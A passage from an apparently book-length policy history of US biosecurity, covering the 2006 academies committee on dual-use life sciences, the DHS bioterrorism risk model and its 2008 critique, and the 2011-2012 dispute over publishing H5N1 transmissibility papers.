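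The committee found a model in the Biological Weapons Convention, which defines its ban mainly by purpose and so does not need updating when scientists make a new agent. That works for a treaty between governments, which can argue about one another's purposes. A criminal law has to be more specific, because a laboratory manager who can check whether a microbe is on a list may not be able to tell whether its properties are dangerous enough to need a permit.

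The government kept the select agent list. In 2010 President Obama ordered agencies to identify the highest-risk agents on it for stricter security, in effect ranking them. The 2012 policy on dual-use research also relied on a list of agents.

The committee's most distinctive concern was the misuse of bioregulators, small natural compounds that carry or adjust many of the chemical signals controlling the immune, nervous and hormonal systems. Some experts told the committee that people could use these compounds to disrupt how the body regulates itself, and that this was becoming more feasible as medicine got better at delivering drugs to particular tissues. A list of dangerous microbes would not cover this threat, because bioregulators are not microbes.

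The committee offered this as expert opinion and described no programme or group attempting it. It noted that bioregulators fall under the treaties on both biological and chemical weapons, and suggested the 2008 review of the chemical treaty could build on the overlap. No one has publicly identified a terrorist attack with a bioregulator in the twenty years since.

### The web of protection

The committee compared its overall approach with the way a town protects itself from fire. Because a town cannot station a fire engine on every block, it relies on building codes, smoke detectors, sprinklers, hydrants and insurance together. The committee called its own combination of measures a "web of protection" and did not claim that it would stop every attack.

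Several layers of defense protect better if they fail independently. Three independent measures that each stop half of all attempts let one in eight through, but if all three rely on the same colleague noticing something odd, they fail together and half get through. Much of what the committee proposed for scientists (codes of conduct, better training and a network for reporting suspicious work) depends on honest researchers noticing a problem. Layers that do not, such as hospitals and disease surveillance, are therefore worth more than their place at the end of the committee's list suggests.

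The report made five recommendations. The committee wanted governments to keep research results as open as possible, to take a broader view of threats than lists of specific agents allow, and to bring more scientific expertise into the security agencies. It also wanted scientists around the world to develop a shared sense of responsibility, and governments to strengthen public health services.

### Openness and the culture of science

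The committee argued for openness mainly because defenders need it. Nobody can predict which result in one field will help in another, and restricting publication would slow down the people developing vaccines. Secrecy had been easier to maintain around nuclear weapons because a few institutions did the sensitive work, whereas thousands of laboratories in many countries did potentially sensitive biology. The committee endorsed a 1985 presidential directive under which the results of basic research stay unrestricted unless the government classifies them. Suber (2006), who wrote about the movement for free access to scientific papers, drew attention to this support for "free and open" exchange.

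The committee's best example for openness was SARS, the respiratory disease that spread in 2003. Scientists isolated the virus and posted its whole genome on the internet within six weeks, so laboratories everywhere could start work on tests and treatments. Similarly, researchers in China released the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and vaccine developers began work within days. These cases support openness about a disease that is already spreading, but they are weaker evidence for openness about an experiment that might create a new danger. The committee accepted that a detailed "recipe" for a weapon might justify suppression, but it "labored without much success" to define such exceptions.

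The committee wanted codes of conduct and ethics for scientists, but acknowledged that there was little evidence on whether they worked and that a determined terrorist would ignore them. It put more faith in the example set by senior scientists. It also imagined a worldwide network through which researchers could report suspicious work, modelled on ProMED-mail, an online service that shares early reports of disease outbreaks and that then had more than 30,000 subscribers. The committee recognised that people might use such a network to settle personal scores, and that posting some reports could inform an attacker.

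The comparison with ProMED-mail has a flaw that the committee did not discuss. Doctors can see and report patients in an outbreak, but the colleagues of someone who misuses biology in secret may have nothing to notice until the harm is done.

Progress was slow. D'Agostino and Martin (2009) reported in *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* that the Graham-Talent commission was still calling for an effort to make life scientists aware of security at the end of 2008. They doubted that voluntary measures would be enough and preferred government enforcement, with a compulsory online course for students and research money conditional on following safety rules. International guidelines for scientists' codes of conduct, agreed at Tianjin in China, did not appear until 2021, and no reporting network of the kind the committee described has become established.

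The committee also thought that strict security rules might hurt poorer countries, which faced natural epidemics every day and had little reason to spend scarce money on bioterrorism. A University of Toronto report made the same argument that February and, according to Canadian Underwriter (2006), called for its own global network of scientists. Peter Singer of the same university sat on Lemon and Relman's committee, so the two reports do not independently support each other. Both warned of a "collision course" between security and development.

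### The advisers to the intelligence agencies

The report's most specific recommendation, which built on a proposal by the Robb-Silberman commission, was to create by law a scientific advisory group to help the intelligence agencies anticipate biological threats.

The committee had considered whether an existing body could do the work. One candidate was Bio-Chem 2020, a small panel of scientists and analysts that the Defense Intelligence Agency had run since 1998. It served mainly that agency, whose director could close it at any time, and it could not examine the most sensitive intelligence. The other was the NSABB, which advised on the oversight of research and had no budget of its own. The committee concluded that converting either would amount to creating a new body.

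The report recommended that the new group have its own money and staff, full access to relevant intelligence, and the freedom to choose subjects for study. The group would independently review the agencies' technical judgements and issue reports in open and classified versions.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence did set up a Biological Sciences Experts Group. Aftergood (2010), in *Experts Advise IC on Classified Biosecurity Activities*, described its original design from an internal paper that probably dated from 2006. The plan was for 12 outside scientists, supported by a larger network of specialists, much as the academy committee had suggested. They would advise all the intelligence agencies, for instance on how to collect information and interpret results. In other ways the group fell short of the recommendation:

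| | What the committee proposed | The experts group |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | Congress, by law | The intelligence director's office |
| Own analysis | Yes, including on subjects it chose | Its founding paper ruled out intelligence analysis |
| Publication | Open and classified reports | Nearly everything classified |

In August 2010 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence answered a freedom-of-information request by refusing to disclose any fact about the actions or accomplishments of its group of bioscience advisers (Aftergood 2010, *ODNI Advisors on Bio Sciences Keep Low Profile*). The group was set up partly to make intelligence judgements more reliable, and it may have given excellent advice, but the public had no way to tell.

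The National Academies later did related work through a standing committee that brings together national security officials and biotechnology experts. It is meant to identify capabilities that interest the security agencies and discuss what might prevent their adoption. This helps officials learn about the science, but the committee's role is not to check whether intelligence estimates are right.

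### Public health

The committee openly repeated earlier reports when it called for stronger public health services, faster diagnosis and better coordination among agencies. It was more original in asking for incentives to develop drugs that work against many agents, and for general methods that could quickly produce a vaccine against an unexpected disease. Companies had little reason to invest in products that only a government might buy, and then only in an emergency.

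In December 2006 Congress created a federal authority to fund the development of such vaccines and medicines. Many others had also pressed for this, so the committee deserves only part of the credit. The general approach worked in 2020, when companies adapted methods developed over many years and had coronavirus vaccines in use within twelve months. But the pandemic also exposed the shortages and poor coordination that the committee had warned about.

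### The forecasts after twenty years

The committee avoided predicting attacks but repeated several dated or measurable forecasts about technology, which readers can now check.

| Forecast in 2006 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2010 one laboratory worker could read or write about 10 billion letters of DNA a day | True for reading DNA, but much too optimistic for writing it |
| The price of made-to-order DNA would fall from about $2 to 1 cent per letter pair within a couple of years | Suppliers still typically charge several cents |
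| Scientists would make complete microbial genomes by 2010 | An American team announced the first bacterial one in 2008 |
| RNA interference would grow by about 30 percent a year until 2010 | Large drug companies began to abandon the field around 2010, and regulators approved the first drug in 2018 |

The price forecast should have looked doubtful even in 2006. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council reported that the price had fallen from between $10 and $12 to about $2 in the five years to 2005, roughly a fivefold drop. Reaching 1 cent in a couple of years would have required a further 200-fold drop. The committee seems to have accepted some industry forecasts without comparing them with the trend it had just described.

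CRISPR was the biggest surprise within the ten-year horizon. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) names it as one of three techniques that have driven modern biotechnology. The committee's report already included the other two, copying DNA and reading it quickly. CRISPR confirms the committee's view that major techniques can arrive unannounced, but it also undercuts the claim about months, because a good list drawn up in 2006 would not have had this gap until the technique appeared in 2012.

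The committee also warned that the United States might soon lose its lead in the life sciences. Nineteen years later, members of a congressional commission were still urging the country to "remain in the lead", according to Bio.News' *NSCEB members tell BIO 2025 about biotech and national security* (2025). The remark suggests that the lead had lasted longer than the committee feared, though Bio.News belongs to the industry's trade association, which benefits from such warnings.

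The report's forecast of misuse is its hardest to judge. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council wrote of the "virtual inevitability" that someone would turn new technologies to harmful ends, reasoning that people had done so with every earlier major category of technology. This is a reasonable expectation over an unlimited period, but it does not specify when, on what scale or by whom, and it does not account for how scarce tacit knowledge might be. By the end of 2016, when the report's ten-year horizon ended, nobody had publicly identified an attack with a new kind of biological weapon. The committee had not predicted one by then, so the absence of an attack does not disprove the forecast.

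## Computing the risk of bioterrorism, 1999 to 2010

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was ranking biological threats by computer while Lemon and Relman's committee, which it helped sponsor, was declining to rank them. DHS finished its first bioterrorism risk assessment on 31 January 2006. It calculated risk by assigning numbers to threat, vulnerability and consequence and multiplying them. The demand for such a calculation dated from 1999, when Congress's auditors noticed that the government was spending billions of dollars without one.

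### The auditors' request

The president requested $10 billion for counterterrorism in the 2000 budget, up from $6.7 billion the year before. Members of Congress had heard conflicting testimony about how easily terrorists could cause mass casualties, and they asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) to investigate. According to GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (1999), a group without a state's help would need a relatively high degree of sophistication to cause mass casualties with most biological agents. No federal agency had defined "mass casualties". The health department planned for 1,000 casualties, a number it admitted was arbitrary.

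Intelligence agencies had written formal estimates of what foreign terrorists might do. FBI analysts had views about domestic terrorists but had never put them in an authoritative document, and nobody had carried out a national risk assessment. GAO therefore doubted whether the health department's planned medical stockpile was the best investment. Like the Gilmore panel that year, it warned that programmes based only on worst cases would be out of proportion to the threat.

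GAO recommended that the FBI write the missing threat assessment and then sponsor a national risk assessment, updated as threats changed. The FBI agreed, and in January 2003 it published a single counterterrorism assessment. On that basis GAO marked both recommendations as implemented, which was generous. By GAO's own description, the document covered terrorist groups, their motives and capabilities, and the likelihood of attack, with "some discussion" of weapons of mass destruction. The description doesn't mention a basis for setting priorities among programmes, which GAO had also asked for.

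The anthrax letters arrived in the meantime. A prompt assessment might not have helped, because GAO had asked about domestic terrorists working outside state-run laboratories, and the FBI eventually blamed a man who worked in an Army laboratory.

### The priority categories

Health officials could not wait for a risk assessment before deciding which diseases laboratories should be able to recognise. Congress began an initiative in 1999 to prepare the health system for bioterrorism, and it put the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in charge of the planning, as Rotz, Khan and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Assessment of Potential Biological Terrorism Agents*, describe. That June, specialists in infectious disease, public health, intelligence and law enforcement met to compare agents on four criteria:

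- how much illness and death the agent could cause
- how far it could reach into a large population
- how much fear and disruption it would provoke
- what special preparations health services would need

The officials weighted the criteria and sorted the agents into categories A, B and C, with A the first priority for preparation.

None of the four criteria concerns whether any group wants to use the agent. This suits the purpose, since a hospital has to recognise a disease regardless of who spread it. But an agent's being in category A does not mean that an attack with it is likely. The category also does not show why an agent is a concern, which may be a high death rate for one agent and widespread panic for another.

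The categories shaped the calculation that followed. DHS modelled 28 agents, all from the CDC's list, and ranked them because officials elsewhere in government had said they expected agents to be grouped by risk.

### How the federal model worked

A presidential directive of April 2004 made DHS responsible for regular assessments of the biological threat, according to the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007). DHS chose probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers had developed for nuclear reactors. Its main tool is the event tree, a diagram that splits an attack into successive steps and gives each branch a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence, which DHS multiplied by an estimate of the resulting deaths. The Office of Technology Assessment had estimated deaths but not probabilities.

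DHS asked experts for the probabilities in its model because it had almost no records of biological attacks. Reactor engineers, by contrast, can often use records of how often a pump or valve has failed. The academy committee that later reviewed the model understood that most of the experts came from Battelle, a research contractor in Ohio. DHS said that intelligence analysts had supplied the judgements about terrorists.

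The tree had 17 stages. In 12, the attackers made a choice, and in the other five, the authorities had a chance to detect or stop them. The number of paths ranged from 1,184 for one agent to 192,928 for another. The experts gave a best guess and a range for each probability, so the computer drew 500 sets of probabilities for each agent and calculated the result each time. The final chart showed an average and a range for each of the 28 agents.

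### An invented example

Suppose a group attempts an attack and must choose between two agents, X and Y. The steps are abstract and the numbers are invented.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| The group chooses this agent | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The group gets it to work | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| The authorities fail to stop the attack | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the whole path | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Deaths if the attack succeeds | 200 | 5,000 |
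| Expected deaths per attempt | 24 | 10 |

The expected loss for X is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 200, or 24 deaths. X ranks first, although a successful attack with Y would kill 25 times as many people.

Now suppose a second expert puts the group's chance of getting Y to work at one in ten, not one in a hundred. The expected loss for Y rises to 100 deaths, four times that of the next agent. A third expert's estimate of one in a thousand would reduce it to a single death. The group, the agents and the defences are the same in all three cases. Getting Y to work depends largely on tacit knowledge, the subject on which specialists disagreed most, and few past attempts could have shown which of them was right.

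Errors at different steps can also multiply. If the experts' estimates are double the true value at each of three steps, the final estimate is eight times too high.

### Attackers who respond

In 2006 DHS asked the National Academies to review the method. A National Research Council committee chaired by the decision analyst Gregory Parnell published its review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*, in September 2008. Its most important objection concerned the 12 stages at which attackers make choices. Terrorists, unlike the parts of a machine, can see which defences a government has built and choose a different means of attack. The committee cited the attacks of 11 September as an example of such adaptation.

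In the invented example, suppose the government buys a defence against X that reduces the chance of the authorities failing from 0.4 to 0.04. The benefit depends on how the attackers choose:

| How the attackers choose | Expected deaths before the defence | Expected deaths after it |
|---|---|---|
| X 60 percent of the time and Y 40 percent, whatever the defences | 34 | 12.4 |
| Whichever agent has the higher expected deaths | 40 | 25 |

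With fixed probabilities, the defence seems to save about 22 lives per attempt, but it saves only 15 if the attackers switch to Y. An official using the fixed probabilities would overvalue a defence against one agent compared with a measure that works against both, such as more hospital capacity.

The National Academies committee wrote in *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, its review's chapter on the model, that if scientists discovered that one agent was far more effective than anyone had thought, the model's probability that terrorists would choose it would stay the same. The committee concluded that the analysis should produce these probabilities instead of taking them from experts at the start.

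### Complexity and missing units

The committee also thought much of the model's detail was unnecessary. If an expert thinks the chance of success is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.1, the average is 0.055, and using that single number gives the same expected deaths as running the calculation many times with each value. This also holds for a sequence of steps if uncertainty about each step is independent of uncertainty about the others. The committee therefore advised asking experts for single probabilities. DHS replied that its leaders needed to see the ranges because they would otherwise have accepted a simple ranking from 1 to 28 as sound. The ranges aren't needed to calculate the average, but an official who sees only an average of 55 expected deaths would not know that the true figure might be 10 or 100.

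The committee objected more strongly to how the department presented its results. DHS had divided every agent's risk by the total, so that the 28 averages added up to 1. In the invented example, X would score 0.71 and Y 0.29. If a new treatment cut deaths from both by two-thirds, the scores would still be 0.71 and 0.29. An official can use these relative scores to help divide a fixed budget among agents, but not to judge whether the budget is too large or whether last year's spending did any good.

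The scale also hid a mistake in how the model calculated the average number of attacks a group would complete before somebody stopped it. If each further attack has a 90 percent chance of escaping the authorities, the average is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10. The formula in the DHS report gave 1.25, and a corrected version that DHS sent to the committee gave 91. DHS called the first a typographical error and said the problem had no effect on the published results, since it altered the risk of every agent in the same proportion. That would leave the ranking unchanged, but it also means that nobody could have noticed the mistake from the results.

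### What the committee recommended

Several of the review's 13 recommendations concern ordinary good practice. The committee wanted DHS to define its technical terms, document its sources well enough for outside scientists to check them, merge or drop stages that added little, and build a model that ran quickly enough for officials to test new assumptions. It also wanted a way to assess newly recognised threats rapidly.

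The committee asked DHS to move beyond measuring risk to comparing ways of reducing it. The alternatives it suggested, described in the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, all treat terrorists as people with goals:

- **Red teaming** assigns people to play the attackers and try to win. It is fairly cheap and can reveal weaknesses that officials have overlooked, but it does not show how to divide money among defences.
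- **A decision tree** keeps most of the event tree but replaces the probabilities of terrorists' choices with a rule that they pick the option with the worst expected result.
- **An optimisation model** works in three rounds. The government invests in defences, the attackers see them and choose, and the government then limits the damage with what it has already bought. The computer looks for the affordable set of defences that leaves the attackers' best option least harmful.
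- **Game theory** treats the problem as a contest. In the version the committee described, the computer plays the game many times with different uncertain values and counts how often each choice turns out best.

The committee conceded that each of these might be inadequate alone. But it advised the government not to base decisions on the existing model until DHS had corrected the faults and brought in an independent technical panel to oversee the work. It thought the rankings were probably skewed, though no one could determine by how much.

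### The department's reply

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had received a draft in January 2008 for a security check, and used it to dispute the findings. Its *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008) argued that the interim report of 2007 had called the method "adequate but incomplete", and that little had happened since to justify rejecting it. The committee explained that it had seen the full risk assessment only after finishing the interim report. DHS answered that it had sent copies to the chairman, another member and the academies' staff in October 2006, months before the interim report came out.

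In reply to the main objection, the department said that its analysts had already considered terrorists' goals when they estimated the probabilities. It pointed out that committee member Stephen Pollock had defended this possibility at a meeting in February 2007. DHS also thought the committee's alternatives assumed that terrorists know too much. An attacker who always picks the worst option has to know which option that is, and even the government's models could not always predict the consequences of an attack. In the invented example, the attackers would have to know the chance of getting Y to work, and the three experts' guesses range from one in a thousand to one in ten. DHS argued that a realistic model would use the consequences terrorists expect, but that nobody had the data to do this.

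The committee had partly anticipated this criticism. It described its estimates as conservative, meaning that attackers with other aims or less knowledge would do less harm than the model assumed. This is reassuring to someone designing defences, but for deciding how to divide spending between bioterrorism and influenza, the estimates are another worst case of the kind GAO had warned about in 1999.

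The department's argument also has a gap. An analyst can allow for terrorists' intentions when estimating what they will do against this year's defences. But to compare 50 possible new defences, the government has to either get 50 more estimates from the analyst or assume that terrorists will not react to any of the new ones.

DHS had a stronger case against the chapter on epidemics. The committee had called the department's model of contagious disease too complex for the available data. DHS said the committee had examined slides of a proposal for the 2008 edition, and that the 2006 assessment had used that kind of model for only six of the 28 agents. It added that the chapter repeated, without credit, parts of an email from an outside scientist who had attended part of one briefing.

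The department also said that a simpler analysis it ran alongside the event tree, which scored agents on several criteria, had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the priorities. This suggests that the ranking did not depend entirely on the tree, but the department produced both analyses, and they could share the same mistakes.

Supporting material from the Department of Homeland Security lists risk specialists the department had consulted on whether event trees are suitable for analyzing terrorism. They included Vicki Bier, whose research the committee had cited in support of its own view. The department concluded that specialists disagreed about the method, and that this was no reason to discard the results.

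The published review was somewhat milder than the draft, though it still advised against using the 2006 model. In the draft, as DHS quoted it, the committee wrote that the model "does not consider" intelligent adversaries, which became "does not properly model" them in the final version. The committee also claimed in the draft that the decision tree, which Parnell himself had developed, "resolves" all the major deficiencies, and later changed this to "has the potential to resolve" them.

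Outsiders could not settle the argument because the 2006 assessment was classified. DHS noted that even the academies' peer reviewers had been unable to read it. The reviewers had to judge the committee's criticism from the committee's description of the assessment.

### Later editions and the 2026 bill

In October 2008 DHS announced that it would adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in future editions of its bioterrorism risk assessment, which it planned to issue every two years (Department of Homeland Security's *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008)). It said it had already corrected the repeated-attack formula for the 2008 edition and added indirect economic losses and damage to agriculture and the environment. It planned to start work on decision models in 2009. It kept the relative scale, in a version that Pollock had helped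 improve by email in 2006, because White House officials said they preferred a relative scale.

DHS also extended its assessments to chemical, radiological and nuclear terrorism. According to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), the department had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments since 2004. Of the 12 government response plans GAO identified, the assessments had directly informed only two and indirectly informed seven more. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011) had urged closer coordination on the assessments between DHS and the health department, which buys the medicines.

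By then GAO, which had complained in 1999 that no risk assessments existed, was examining whether anyone used them. Its figures cover only response plans, so the assessments may have had more influence on other decisions, such as which vaccines to develop, though a response plan is an obvious place to use a ranking of risks.

Some members of Congress now want the next assessment to cover engineering biology, the systematic redesign of living cells. In April 2026 Senators Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the *Engineering Biology Readiness Act* (2026). It is intended to extend the annual briefings on the National Biodefense Strategy and to require analysis and recommendations on the risks of engineering biology. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated that November, cites the bill as an example of how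 Congress might direct the next biodefence threat assessment, which would also consider how to modernise the relevant laws and programmes.

The 2006 event tree started from a list of known agents, each with at least some medical or military history. The method would be hard to apply to an organism that nobody has made, because experts would have to guess at almost every step, and a tenfold disagreement would be unsurprising. Assessors can also grade such dangers in words, as the National Academies did in 2018.

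The Senate referred the bill to its homeland security committee. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and the proposal will have to start again.

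## The H5N1 publication decision of 2011 and 2012

In the autumn of 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which grew out of Fink's proposal, whether two journals should publish papers on how H5N1 influenza, or bird flu, might come to spread between mammals. The board advised against publishing them in full in December, then reversed its advice in March 2012. It made its reasons public both times, so outsiders can compare them.

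H5N1 spreads easily among birds and rarely infects people. About 60 percent of the people known to have caught it had died, according to a February 2012 World Health Organization report, although doctors may have missed mild cases. The virus had hardly ever passed between people, but health officials feared that it might evolve to do so more easily. Before the two papers, nobody knew whether it could adapt to spread between mammals.

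### An adviser without a veto

According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the board had no legal authority to control publication or require changes. It advises the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which can pass the advice on to authors and editors, who may ignore it. The government can classify research or stop funding it, but either step would have come late for these two studies, which it had already funded openly. One of them was done in a Dutch hospital.

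In June 2007 the board had proposed a framework for overseeing dual-use research. It defined research "of concern" as work that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could *directly* misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. Scientists would check their own projects against this definition, and their institutions would review any that met it. The framework also included a method for weighing the risks and benefits of publishing results, with options such as changing the content, delaying publication or limiting who received the results. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* records that successive administrations did not officially respond to the proposal until late 2011. The board therefore had a method for judging papers, but no working system to bring the experiments to its attention earlier.

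### The advice to withhold

Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted his H5N1 paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted his to *Nature*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research for both. Fouchier had already announced his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, in language dramatic enough to attract the attention of counterterrorism officials, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

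The board unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. It also wanted the authors to explain the benefits of the research and their safety precautions. HHS agreed and sent the recommendations to the authors and editors. In a statement of 20 December 2011, it called the recommendations "non-binding". The government promised to find a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

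In January, 22 members of the board explained their reasoning in *Science*, in an article included among the official statements in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They wrote that assessing the risk meant considering the intent and capability of anyone who might do harm, the vulnerability of the public and the state of preparedness, but they did not estimate anyone's intent or capability. They based their case on the possible consequences. They asked whether someone could use the details to cause a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918, and judged the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude".

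That reasoning is defensible when the worst outcome is bad enough, and the members strengthened it with a second argument. They thought the main benefit came from the finding that the virus could adapt, because governments could then prepare for a natural pandemic, and that the details added less benefit and most of the risk. If so, a journal could keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm by publishing the finding without the details. The argument works only if the two can be separated and if scientists who need the details can get them another way.

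Stanley Lemon and David Relman, whose 2006 committee had argued for openness but struggled to define the exceptions, co-wrote the article. They now thought the H5N1 work was such an exception. In 2005, by contrast, the board had quickly supported publication of the work on the 1918 virus, according to *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014). The editor of *Science* had complained about the intervention even then, but in 2011 both journals held the papers back.

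The board worried mainly about deliberate misuse. According to the later review *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work were a secondary concern, at least at first.

### The pause and the Geneva meeting

On 20 January 2012 the authors and other influenza researchers, about 40 in all, announced that they would stop certain H5N1 experiments for 60 days to allow time for an international discussion. American agencies said they would also observe the pause, which lasted about a year.

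The World Health Organization (WHO) worried that if an American board kept the results from the countries that had supplied the viruses, those countries would have less reason to send more samples. Countries with bird flu outbreaks send virus samples to laboratories abroad through a WHO network. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's members had agreed that countries sharing samples should also share in the benefits. The samples used in both studies had come through the network before that agreement.

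WHO invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February, including some directly involved in the research or its publication and some from countries where the virus was circulating. Under tight security, they read the complete papers and the shortened versions. They agreed that the shortened versions were not a workable option. The group preferred full publication, once the authorities had reviewed laboratory safety and someone had explained the studies to the public. The board's acting chairman, Paul Keim, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, did not support full publication, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*.

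WHO had asked the participants for practical, short-term answers and told them not to debate the wider social questions. Participants in such a meeting can judge well whether influenza data help influenza laboratories, but they are much less able to judge whether terrorists could use the data. Seton Hall University's *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research* asked whether the talks that followed would include people who thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

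### Sharing with some readers only

The Geneva participants saw the appeal of sending the details only to surveillance laboratories and vaccine researchers, and they tried to work out how to do it. Someone would have to decide who qualified and run the system under the laws of many countries, and nobody had settled who would be liable for a leak. Withholding the details might also achieve little, because the participants thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed.

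Secrecy is also hard to keep among a large group. Suppose that 100 laboratories received the details, and that each independently had a 1 percent chance of letting them out in a given year. (The numbers are invented.) The chance that all 100 kept the secret for a year would be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the details would probably be out within twelve months. Cutting the list to ten laboratories would raise the chance to about 90 percent, but it would exclude most of the people in affected countries who were supposed to benefit.

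Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, wrote in April that efforts to develop a secure system for sharing the details were continuing. But according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), the discussions that followed the board's first recommendation had led to the conclusion that nobody could develop one quickly, if at all. The board's original advice had depended partly on such a system. In December its members could hope to give the details only to the right people, but by March they had to choose between giving them to everyone and giving them to nobody. That choice would have been harder even if they had learned nothing new about the papers.

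### The reversal in March

HHS reconvened the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity on 29 and 30 March 2012 to review revised versions of both manuscripts. Members questioned Kawaoka and Fouchier, heard unpublished findings about how the virus was evolving in the field, and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further scientific clarification.

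NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides of the split vote:

| Question about Fouchier's paper | The twelve | The six |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse it? | Apparently not, because the modified viruses did not seem both highly harmful and easily spread | Yes, because the viruses seemed about as harmful as the original |
| Would it help surveillance? | It might improve monitoring and decisions about vaccine stocks | Probably not soon, and it might draw attention away from changes that mattered more in nature |
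| What if the details stayed secret? | Other countries might see the United States as withholding health information | Cooperation was essential, but the risk of publishing was greater |

Despite the divided vote, the majority agreed with the minority that some findings should not be published. They wrote that the paper should leave out any added information that would let someone make a virus both highly harmful and easily spread. The two sides therefore differed more over what this paper contained than over openness, and more evidence could in principle have settled that. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said the journal would make sure the final version stated clearly that the animals had not died when they caught the virus from one another. That supports the majority's view, but animals are imperfect stand-ins for people, and the minority were also thinking of how deadly the natural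 virus had been in humans.

The board also seems to have applied a stricter test for secrecy in March than in January. In January, members wrote that the harm of full publication exceeded the benefits. In March, the board favoured unrestricted communication unless the information could be directly misused to pose a "significant and near-term risk", or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. A member who thought the harm slightly greater than the benefit, but not immediate, could have voted to withhold under the January test and to publish under the March one. The board did not explain how much of the reversal came from the new facts rather than the new wording.

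Readers can check some of the new facts. Fouchier told reporters that his paper and a forthcoming study would partly explain the new field evidence. The security briefing remains secret, and it was the only evidence the board heard that directly addressed who might misuse the work. The board did not publish an estimate of how likely misuse was, either in December or in March.

### The authors, the journals and the dissenters

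Kawaoka was not surprised by the reversal. He told CIDRAP News that explaining the importance of his findings for public health had been a key part of the discussion, and Fouchier said the same of his own revised paper (CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012)). *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Philip Campbell, was "delighted" and intended to publish as soon as any legal issues allowed, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Alberts was more cautious because Fouchier's paper still needed further review and the Dutch government had not yet consented.

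Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the six, was angry about the meeting itself. In a letter to Patterson that leaked in April, he called the agenda "one-sided" and complained that the experts who spoke about how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research and would be affected by the decision. Nobody from the front line of H5N1 control had spoken, he wrote, and experts at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had told him that without major new resources the data would not fundamentally change their work. He thought the security briefing almost useless. He also reported that Fouchier had told the meeting of newer results that were not in the manuscript, and asked how the next paper would differ from this one. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against, said the letter made "very valid points". (CIDRAP News'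 *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reported all this, and Osterholm directed the university centre that publishes CIDRAP News, though he declined to comment to its reporters.)

Patterson denied the charge. She replied that staff had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March and had found no comments from Osterholm, that officials from WHO and the Department of Agriculture had covered surveillance, and that many members had called the briefing "thorough and helpful". Her point about the agenda is fair. She answered the complaint about disinterested experts less convincingly, saying that the board's own members were chosen for their impartial expertise. NIH had paid for both studies, ran the board's office and had drawn up the meeting's programme. That was a poor arrangement even if everyone acted in good faith, and Osterholm himself said he was not suggesting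 a sinister motive.

In April 2012 the health secretary and NIH's director agreed that both papers should appear in full. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) wrote that the information had "clear value" for public health and noted that the Dutch government was conducting its own review of Fouchier's work. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

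### The Dutch export licence

Many Dutch officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper but had no law designed for that. The closest was export control, which is meant to keep equipment and know-how from reaching foreign weapons programmes. On 7 March 2012 the health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required a licence (CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012)). Fouchier at first refused to apply. He could have faced up to six years in prison for publishing without a licence, so he applied under protest, and the government granted it in April.

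The European rules cover applied but not fundamental research. Fouchier claimed the exemption for fundamental research, yet elsewhere he described his work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist who had helped to develop the national code of conduct on biosecurity, told Arms Control Law that this was "not so coherent". The two reviews had put Fouchier in an awkward position, because he had to stress how useful his findings were to persuade the American board, and this made them look less like fundamental research.

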